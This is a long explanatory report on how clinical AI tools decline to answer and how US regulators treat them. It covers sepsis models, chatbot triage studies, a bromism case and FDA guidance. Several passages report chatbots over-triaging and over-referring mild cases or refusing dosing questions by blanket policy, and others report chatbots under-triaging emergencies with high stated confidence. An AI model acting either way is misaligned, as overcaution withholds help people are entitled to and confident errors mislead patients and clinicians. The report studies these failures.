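# What regulators and clinicians expect when clinical AI tools say "I don't know"

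## What it means for a clinical AI tool to decline to answer

Clinical AI tools are programs that learn patterns from past medical data and use them to detect disease, estimate risk or answer medical questions. Imaging programs analyze scans and photographs. Risk models run inside the electronic health record and calculate a probability from a patient's data. They are a type of clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations. Medical chatbots use large language models (LLMs), which generate text, to answer questions from clinicians and the public.

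A clinical AI tool's decision to give no answer to the clinical question in a case is called abstention. A tool that never abstains will eventually make a confident error, which is a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt. A tool can also over-defer, which means it abstains on so many cases, or on such easy ones, that patients lose more than they gain.

Suppose a 68-year-old woman becomes breathless ten days after a knee replacement. Her daughter types the symptoms into a chatbot, which replies that it cannot tell whether this is a blood clot in the lung and that her mother should go to an emergency department now. The doctors there order a CT scan, but she cannot hold her breath and the images blur. The hospital's imaging program returns "image quality insufficient" without looking for a clot. On the ward, a risk model is meant to estimate her chance of getting worse overnight, but it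 needs a creatinine result (a blood measure of kidney function) that the laboratory has not reported, so the screen reads "indeterminate".

Each of these responses is an "I don't know", but they require different follow-up. A radiographer has to repeat the scan, and a nurse has to chase the blood test. The chatbot's reply has already sent the patient to people who can help her, so it is a deferral, meaning an abstention that hands the case to a named person or service. The imaging program's message doesn't pass the case to anyone unless the hospital has arranged for a radiologist to pick up rejected scans.

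### The forms it takes

A check that rejects blurred scans is a quality gate. It assesses only the input, before the model runs, so it can reject a scan that shows an obvious clot and accept a sharp one that the model will misread. An indeterminate result comes from the model, either because a required value is missing or because the computed risk falls in a middle band that the developer has chosen not to classify.

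A low-confidence flag is weaker than both. The tool still answers, but attaches a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. A clinician who reads "clot likely, 55%" may still be swayed by the answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own better evidence, can affect how clinicians treat a flagged answer, but has much less effect when the tool shows no answer at all.

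Some tools return a list of possible diagnoses instead of one. With a statistical method called conformal inference, the developer can set how often the list should include the right answer. If the target is 95%, the method builds a set of labels for each patient so that, across all patients, the true label is in the set 95% of the time. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) interprets a set containing both "healthy" and "diseased" as a sign of doubt, and an empty set as meaning that no label was probable enough to include. The guarantee applies to the average across patients, not to any individual patient. Kompa and colleagues compare this to quoting someone the average five-year survival for their cancer when they wanted a figure based on their own features. Whether to count a list as declining to answer is a matter of choice, because a set with both of two possible labels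 doesn't narrow the diagnosis, but a list of four diagnoses out of fifty may be most of what a doctor needed.

A clinical AI tool can leave a question open for now by asking for more information or by deferring to a person, and much earlier research counted these as the same thing. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) measured them separately. It showed three LLMs a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients. Each time, the models had to give a diagnosis, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician, without knowing how much evidence remained. In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two models chose differently on identical evidence. With a quarter of the evidence, Qwen 3.8 asked for more 80% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis 92% of the time once it had three-quarters, and GPT 5.6 Terra deferred more often than Gemini did. Counting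 Qwen's requests and GPT's referrals together as abstentions would hide whether the model was asking for a test result or a doctor.

A clinical AI tool may also refuse because of a policy. For example, a developer may instruct a chatbot never to recommend a drug dose, and the chatbot will then refuse easy dosing questions as well as hard ones. Users can't tell from such a refusal whether the underlying model could have answered correctly.

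Whether a model refuses a request can depend on its instructions rather than on what it knows. *When helpfulness backfires* tested five older LLMs that could match the brand and generic names of common drugs almost perfectly. The researchers then asked for misinformation that only made sense if the brand and the generic were different drugs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests. When the researchers added to the prompt that the model was allowed to reject a request, GPT-4 rejected 32 of the 50 and GPT-4o rejected 31, according to the study's preprint. The models knew the same drug names in both runs, so refusal and compliance are both weak evidence of what a model can work out. Policy refusals do lower the share of questions that get an answer, so a buyer should count them, but separately from expressions of doubt.

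### Reasons for doubt

Missing data is the most common reason to decline, and often the easiest to fix. KevinMD's *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (2026), a physician's essay, lists single facts that can decide a case, such as creatinine clearance, gestational age, the QT interval on a heart tracing or a culture result. Exam questions usually supply such facts, so the essay treats exam scores as weak evidence of safety. Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School makes a similar criticism in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), contrasting benchmarks that focus on final answers with care in which information keeps changing. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) notes that LLMs often fail to recognise when a record contains too little information to support a definite diagnosis, and describes ConfiDx, a model trained specifically to recognise such records.

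A prediction can also be uncertain because the patient is unlike the people in the training data, even when the patient's record is complete. For example, the training data for a risk model built on general medical patients may include hardly anyone ten days out from a knee replacement. Ordering another blood test for such a patient will not help. Kompa and colleagues note that many technical methods for estimating uncertainty amount to measuring how far a new case is from the training data.

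A single risk figure can hide this kind of doubt. Kompa and colleagues trained the same simple model of heart disease 1,000 times, each time on a randomly resampled version of one dataset, and compared how much two patients' predicted risks varied. One patient had a mean risk of 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points. The other had a mean risk of 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. A clinician who saw only the two means couldn't tell that the second patient's prediction varied about twice as much. Kompa and colleagues would flag that patient as needing more information before anyone acts.

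Chatbots can recommend different doses when given the same prompt again, and a doctor who asks only once won't see the variation. *User Beware*, a case series on dosing for patients with kidney impairment, gave several chatbots the same prompts three times. The recommended daily dose varied between repeats by an average of 50% for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, and by 469% for ChatGPT.

Sometimes the evidence is complete but conflicting. For example, a blood test may suggest a clot while an ultrasound of the leg veins finds nothing, or two guidelines may recommend different treatments. A model that combines conflicting signals may produce a middling score, the same as it would for a patient it has almost no information about. Telling the doctor about the conflict would be far more useful than giving the score.

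Medicine cannot settle some questions. Whether a woman who has recovered from a clot should take blood thinners for years depends on how she weighs the risk of bleeding against the risk of another clot, and on events nobody can predict. Kompa and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the model, which better data can reduce, from noise that no amount of further data will remove. The patient's values fall into neither category. A tool is right to decline to give a single answer in such cases, and a better model would decline too.

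Each reason points to a different next step, so a bare "indeterminate" leaves out information the clinician could use. But getting the reason right is hard. In Yang and Wu's test, Qwen kept asking for more information in half of the cases where it already had everything in the record. Some of those requests may have been sensible, since a real clinic could have ordered another test that wasn't in the dataset.

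### Counting answers and silences

Suppose an imaging program reads scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a clot. In the first column the program answers every time, and in the second the developer lets it decline to answer on the 200 scans with the lowest confidence scores.

| | Answers every scan | Sets aside 200 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Clot, program flags it | 85 | 57 |
| Clot, program misses it | 15 | 3 |
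| Clot, no answer | 0 | 40 |
| No clot, program clears the scan | 810 | 703 |
| No clot, program flags one wrongly | 90 | 37 |
| No clot, no answer | 0 | 160 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 85 of 100 (85%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool clears, here 810 of 900 (90%). Coverage is the share of cases that the tool answers, which is 100% in the first column.

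In the second column, coverage drops to 80% and the other measures appear to improve. Among the scans that still get an answer, sensitivity is 95% (57 out of 60) and specificity is 95% (703 out of 740). Overall accuracy on answered cases rises from 89.5% to 95%.

The same model now finds 57 clots instead of 85, and 40 of the 100 patients with clots are among the 200 scans it leaves unanswered. If a radiologist reads those scans within the hour, this is probably a good trade, since the program would have got 65 of them wrong. But if the scans wait until Monday, diagnosis is delayed for 28 people whose clots the program would have caught. An advertised accuracy of 95% is therefore of little use to a buyer without the coverage, which is the share of scans the program answers.

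Results can mislead when they leave out the cases a tool declined to answer. In *User Beware*, the 108% dose variation for Claude excludes the occasions when it declined to recommend a dose. Yang and Wu account for abstentions by reporting accuracy on answered cases alongside coverage, as well as correct diagnoses as a share of all cases. They also ran Qwen with only two options, diagnose or abstain. Adding the option to ask prevented some wrong diagnoses but lost some right ones, so they describe a trade-off and claim no general improvement. Their data, from 50 synthetic patients, can't support a stronger conclusion.

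Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If the program had attached 95% confidence to each of its 800 answers, it would be well calibrated, because 760 of them were right. At 99%, it would be overconfident, because 792 would need to be right. This matters for any tool that abstains below a fixed score, since inflated scores let wrong answers through. But good calibration is not enough. A program that labelled all 1,000 scans "no clot, 90% confident" would be perfectly calibrated, because it would be right 900 times, but it would miss every clot and give no basis for choosing which scans to set aside first.

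### The standard of a trainee

In "Can AI Say 'I Don't Know'?", a short perspective published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2026, Andrea Sikora, Leo Anthony Celi and Raja-Elie Abdulnour judge AI by a standard that hospitals already apply to people. According to CancerConnect's summary, *When AI Can't Say "I Don't Know"*, a new doctor who is unsure about a laboratory result should say so, ask for help and look at the chart again. Many AI tools, however, always produce an answer, even from incomplete or conflicting information.

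According to the summary, AI tools should flag missing or conflicting information, flag questions outside their area, offer more than one explanation or plan where no single answer is clear, and refer low-confidence cases for human review. These recommendations suit chatbots better than imaging programs, which mostly answer one narrow question about a scan of variable quality.

The perspective also borrows a method of assessment from competency-based medical education, which gives residents more independence as they reach defined milestones. *The Hippocratic Oath AI Needs*, an essay from the software company Rain Stella Technologies, reports that the three authors propose an equivalent they call "AI-CBME", which would measure the expression of uncertainty as a competency.

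Commentary on the perspective relies on a 2025 experiment with 300 patient vignettes. NEJM Clinician reports that physicians had validated the vignettes and that each contained a deliberately fabricated clinical detail. LLMs accepted the false detail 50–82% of the time, according to Monnerat's *Can AI Say “I Don’t Know” in Clinical Medicine?*. That is a poor result, but it is only indirect evidence, because failing to spot a planted falsehood is different from failing to admit ignorance. The models are also more than a year old by now. More recently, *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?* (September 2026), by DeBonis and from Sikora's own university, reports that LLMs still do not say "I don't know" by default, but that interventions seem to make them better at identifying their own uncertainty.

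Calls for medical AI to be able to abstain predate chatbots. Kompa and colleagues had already compared abstention to a doctor's instinct to seek a second opinion, and found that four of the most widely cited medical machine learning models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. Celi has since worked on his own design, a March 2026 framework described in MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI*, in which a module scores the model's certainty. When confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system can pause, flag the mismatch, and request specific tests or recommend a specialist. The team was then still building the framework into working systems, so it had no patient outcomes to report.

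A resident's "I don't know" works because a senior doctor is on shift to hear it, and the comparison between AI tools and trainees leaves this out. Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, concludes that a hospital has to define who reviews the flagged outputs and how fast. A resident also learns from the embarrassment of being wrong in front of colleagues, as the Rain Stella essay observes, and software has no counterpart to that.

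A trainee who answered every question with "I don't know" would not pass the year. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma write in their perspective, *Computer Says*, that epistemic humility, the willingness to acknowledge and share the limits of one's knowledge, does not mean playing down real expertise without cause. *Computer Says* leaves open how to tell whether a tool's doubt reflects a real gap in its knowledge or a habit of hedging picked up in training. It would help if health systems tracked how often a tool expresses uncertainty and compared that with its accuracy and with patient outcomes, as CancerConnect's summary proposes. To detect whether a tool declines too often, hospitals would also have to follow up the cases it left unanswered.

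## Documented harms of confident errors and of declining too often

The strongest evidence of harm from clinical AI is a patient injury that doctors have examined and written up. Other evidence includes near misses, which are errors that someone catches before they reach the patient. Field observations come from working clinics or real patient records, and usually show how often a tool fails but not what happened to the patients. Simulations use invented patients, so researchers must infer how the same answer would affect a real one. Most of the best-known evidence on both confident errors and declining too often comes from field observations and simulations.

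### Missed sepsis and false alarms (field observation)

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

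Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the Healthcare IT News report *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reported that at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis but alerted on 18% of all patients. Together these figures imply that about seven in eight patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

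Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical setup, without the tuning that hospitals do before launch. It said that the low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms but miss more sepsis. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. These patients, about 7% of the sepsis cases, appear to be the same 7% that the researchers had cited as a weakness. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone.

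The study counted missed predictions, not injuries, and clinicians may have recognized many of the same patients without an alert. Abstention would probably have helped the other patients little, because a tool can abstain only on cases it can identify as doubtful, and this model gave most patients with sepsis scores that suggested low risk.

The Epic sepsis model's performance depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside researchers measured areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, sicker patients and more people with cancer. A check for unfamiliar patients might have caught some of the poor performance,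 but testing the model locally before launch would have been simpler.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still had the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site, with areas under the curve from 0.82 to 0.92. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases and miss 40%. Only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours.

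Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after too many false ones. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours. This cut the total substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. They counted alerts, not how often staff dismissed them, so their figures show how much alert fatigue a hospital should expect to manage but not how many patients it has harmed. A tool that sends every uncertain case to a nurse for review would add to these interruptions.

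The new version also abstains, in effect, during the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, a routine blood test. Its scores are too variable then, so Epic recommends discarding them. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour, and the researchers excluded them from the accuracy figures. At the University of Michigan, where the share was 30%, out of 100 patients with sepsis, 30 would have no usable score, and the model would flag 42 and miss 28. The 60% describes only the 70 patients with a score. Faster blood tests would help the other 30 more than any change to the model. Until the results arrive, staff need to know that a missing score doesn't mean low risk.

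### Bromide poisoning after chatbot advice (patient injury)

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide on the internet and used it in place of salt for three months. He then came to an emergency department worried that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in the hospital and was still well two weeks after going home.

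The doctors never saw the man's conversation with the chatbot, so nobody knows what it told him. They could only estimate from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The doctors suspect that the man had read about a swap meant for something like cleaning. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticizes the *New York Post* for sensationalizing the case with a headline about dangerous ChatGPT advice.

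If the doctors are right, the chatbot correctly answered a question the man hadn't meant to ask. A low-confidence flag would not have helped, because the chemistry isn't in doubt. Asking what the substitute was for would have been much more likely to help, which is a practical reason to keep Yang and Wu's distinction between asking and deferring. The man had planned his own dietary experiment and might have gone ahead even if the chatbot had refused to answer.

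OpenAI did not dispute the case. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition and that users should not rely on them as a sole source of truth. The spokesperson also said the company trains its products to prompt people to seek professional advice. A single case involving old models can't show how often this happens, but it does establish that a chatbot conversation can contribute to a serious injury.

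### Emergencies that chatbots under-triaged (simulation)

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Three physicians had placed each case on a four-step scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and access to care, which produced 960 responses.

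The study became known for finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure represents 33 of 64 responses and covers only two conditions. The tool got 28 of 32 responses wrong for a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 wrong for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It missed none in a further 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Across all six conditions, the miss rate is 17%.

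In one version of the asthma case, the prompt included test results pointing to impending respiratory failure, but the tool still recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, often because the patient could speak in full sentences. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool often mentioned the dangerous findings in its explanation before reassuring the patient. In borderline cases, its recommendation shifted in 13% of responses when the prompt included someone playing down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise.

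ChatGPT Health's banner directing users to a suicide crisis line also failed. For one patient who had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the prompt also included laboratory results and vital signs. The patient's disclosure alone should trigger the banner, so fixing this has little to do with measuring the model's uncertainty.

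OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports that the company also said the tool is meant for ongoing conversations with follow-up questions. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI dismissed an earlier critical study as a test of an older version. The objection about conversations has some merit. The researchers' prompt required a single letter as the recommendation, even if the tool would normally ask clarifying questions, so the tool could not abstain.

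Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the 60 cases on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They either kept the original wording or rewrote it as a patient would, and either required the model to answer with a letter or let it answer freely. The table gives the under-triage rate for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

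| Wording of the case | Model must choose a letter | Model answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's style | 21% | 50% |

Every free answer counted as a miss was in the "within 24–48 hours" category, but the full answers were more cautious than that label suggests. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, see a clinician the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free answers made the next step depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. A physician who reviewed 23 of the answers rated 20 as clinically safe and did not agree that the asthma case had to count as an emergency.

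Forcing the models to choose a letter did not always help. In the team's earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three of five models recommended emergency care in all 25 answers when they could respond freely, but in no more than 6 of 25 when they had to choose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how they scored it. Their test also stopped after one message. Telling a patient to check her ketones is good advice if she has the test strips and acts on the result, but neither study measured whether patients would.

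Chatbots missed fewer psychiatric emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave the chatbots 112 invented cases, each in one message that contained all the relevant facts. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), recommending care within 24–48 hours in all 23. In these cases, they often identified severe deterioration but assigned a lower urgency because the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not violent.

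The chatbots rated their confidence as "high" in all 23 of those errors, and in 96% of their answers overall. Withholding low-confidence answers would have caught none of the missed emergencies, though a rule that sent patients with specified warning signs straight to emergency care might have caught some. The messages had a median length of 564 words, far more than most people would type, so real users may get worse answers unless the chatbot asks good questions. Developers have since replaced the models in all of these tests, so the rates may not hold for current models.

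### Chatbots that refer too many people (simulation)

These experiments also measured unnecessary referral. Ramaswamy and colleagues included four conditions that patients could safely monitor at home, such as a viral sore throat. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of the 128 responses about these conditions. The rate was 34% when the prompt included findings such as vital signs and test results, and 95% when it gave only symptoms and history.

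Some of this caution is reasonable. One of the four conditions was bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult, and the tool recommended more than home care in 31 of 32 responses. A doctor who heard only that description over the phone might well want to see the patient too. The tool referred more people when it had less information, which is roughly what a safe tool should do, but a few follow-up questions could have avoided some of the visits.

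In the study, the tool recommended going to the emergency department immediately in 35 of 160 responses (22%) about patients who needed a doctor within 24–48 hours. This contradicts Healthcare Brew's report that the tool sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency room, though the report may be accurate for the mildest cases.

Over-triage was far more common than under-triage in the psychiatric test. The chatbots made 786 errors, and in 763 of them, about 45% of all answers, they rated the case as too urgent. That is about 33 for every missed emergency. They did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week, placing only 20% of them correctly. But the right level was often debatable, as two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

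A recommendation to see a doctor answers the question of urgency, so over-triage is not the same as over-deferral. But a user can't tell whether "see a doctor" reflects a judgment about the illness or a chatbot's default when it is unsure, and the visit costs the same either way. Thomas Schenk, chief medical officer of the care management company Paradigm, told Healthcare Brew that chatbots need to "err on the side of caution" because patients may leave out important facts. Whether one fewer missed emergency justifies 33 early or needless assessments depends on how many people follow the advice and how crowded the clinics are, neither of which simulations can measure.

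### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand (field observation)

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for roughly 4.5 million patients, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist elsewhere. Results could take weeks. Google developed a program that could, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes, and its researchers studied the program in 11 Thai clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what the researchers observed and what nurses told them.

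The program was designed to reject low-quality images because its developers had trained it on high-quality scans. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's 2020 report on the study. A later review in Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39%. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected photograph and thought the trip unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing images so that the program would accept them.

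The program was good at reading the images it accepted. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The program's sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91%, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked its work, and specificity was about 95% for both. The program's results led to referrals for 2,412 patients (31.5%). That total combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so it can't be used to work out how many people made an avoidable trip.

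*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012), which did not involve AI, followed 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were unreadable. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some, and 28% again had unreadable photographs. If Thai patients were similar, most of those with rejected images had healthy eyes, but a nurse who ignored every rejection would have missed a meaningful number with disease. The comparison is loose because the Scottish patients were 72 on average and may have developed retinopathy between screenings.

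Better abstention could have prevented many of these trips. The simplest fix was better lighting. Lowering the quality threshold would also have reduced rejections, but at the risk of confident errors on blurred images. Alternatively, a remote specialist could have reviewed each rejected photograph first and called in only the patients who needed an examination. Nurses had been sending photographs to remote specialists before the program began, and in the 2022 study regional specialists already reviewed every image.

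Slow internet connections caused other delays. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours, although some people had been waiting since 6 a.m. The slow connection would have delayed screening even if the program had never rejected an image.

Unusually, Google's own researchers documented the problem. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* presents the fieldwork as a way to learn how algorithms might "inadvertently hinder" diagnosis. The problem also occurs outside Thailand. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that in a Temple University study in Philadelphia, photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A strict quality gate therefore turns away more patients at sites without an eye specialist, where the tool is needed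 most.

### Why neither harm is well counted

Doctors nearly missed the chatbot's role in the bromide case. The man first told them that he took no medications or supplements, and he explained the salt substitute only after treatment had eased his psychosis. A blood test can detect bromide, but it can't show where a patient got the idea to take it. The case reached the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, because his doctors had published it in a journal. A near miss is even less likely to be recorded there, because there is no harm for doctors to write up.

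Official reporting systems have similar limits. The US Food and Drug Administration's MAUDE database collects reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Someone has to suspect the device before filing a report, and a general-purpose chatbot whose maker says it is not for diagnosis or treatment doesn't fit easily into a system for medical devices. ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, publishes a yearly list of the top health technology hazards, but the list ranks concerns and doesn't count injuries, so it can't provide a rate for either kind of harm.

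Tracing a missed diagnosis to software is difficult even inside a hospital. If a patient with sepsis gets antibiotics six hours late, the chart shows when the doctor ordered them, but not whether a low risk score had reassured the doctor. *AI in the hands of imperfect users* (Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, 2022) cites studies that found automation bias in physicians across levels of expertise. When this bias leads to a mistake, the record will usually attribute the decision to the physician.

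Large validations can also undercount a model's errors. Wong, Currey and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so the model's misses would not include a patient whose sepsis nobody treated. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and makes the model look more accurate.

Deferring too often leaves even less evidence. A patient who can't afford the trip to a second clinic appears in the records as a missed appointment, if at all. When a chatbot sends someone to an emergency department for a minor complaint, the person goes home reassured and nobody files an incident report. Scotland's retinal screening service arranged a different kind of eye examination for people whose photographs were unreadable, but for years its staff did not routinely enter the results in the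 central database.

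## What United States regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Documents on clinical AI vary widely in legal force. Statutes and the regulations issued under them are binding. Final guidance describes how FDA currently interprets the law, and the word "should" in it marks a recommendation. Draft guidance is a proposal that FDA has published for comment. FDA uses discussion papers to collect ideas, without committing to any of them.

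Most of what FDA has written on missing data, uncertainty and refusal is in nonbinding documents. The device statute does not list the cases in which software must decline to answer. A developer may depart from the nonbinding documents if its approach satisfies the law, so they are most useful as a guide to what an FDA reviewer is likely to ask.

### Which tools count as devices

Roughly speaking, software is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of this definition. To qualify for the exemption, a software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

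1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

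The health secretary can bring an exempt function back under regulation by finding, in a formal order, that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

None of the three tools in the knee replacement case would qualify under FDA's reading. The imaging program analyzes a CT scan, so it fails the first criterion. The chatbot gave advice to the patient's daughter, who is not a health professional. The ward model warns of problems in the next few hours, which leaves staff little time to check its reasoning.

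However, FDA has changed its reading of the criteria. Critics of the agency's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions the statute did not contain, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version with a minor correction on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that FDA had made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

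The most important change for abstention concerns tools that give a single answer. Under its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA still interprets the third criterion as covering software that offers options, such as a ranked or unranked list of possible treatments. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails the criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, which means it does not plan to enforce the device requirements even though the software does not qualify for the exemption.

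FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of similar products, several of which calculate risk scores.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of a future heart attack or other cardiovascular event, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same score, but for the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
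| One care pathway for a patient with chronic low back pain | A care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| One diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, when the alternatives are highly improbable | A definitive diagnosis from medical images or waveforms |

The last row matters most for confident errors, because an overconfident tool presents one diagnosis when it should present three. The leniency depends on one diagnosis being shown only when that is appropriate, whether the tool or its developer decides. FDA gives no figure for "highly improbable" and sets no test for proving it. With a well-calibrated model, a developer could show one diagnosis only when the model gives the rest a combined probability below 2%, and then check that rule against real cases. If the model is badly calibrated, the same rule could hide the correct diagnosis from the doctor.

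FDA's leniency does not extend to software that reads images or supports urgent decisions, and in its examples a professional reviews the output and makes the final decision. Even so, Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* that the guidance relaxed key device requirements for many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses, and that safety research has to keep up with their deployment. If FDA does not review a tool, the hospital buying it may be the first outside party to examine how it handles uncertainty.

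### Missing data and urgent decisions

FDA gives its most direct advice about uncertainty when discussing the fourth criterion, on independent review. It recommends that the software's output include relevant "knowns/unknowns" about the patient, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. In one example, a tool lists treatment options for kidney failure and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the medical record. In another, a tool suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on how far they walk. It reports the number of days without step data and warns when daily counts vary a lot, since either could affect the recommendation.

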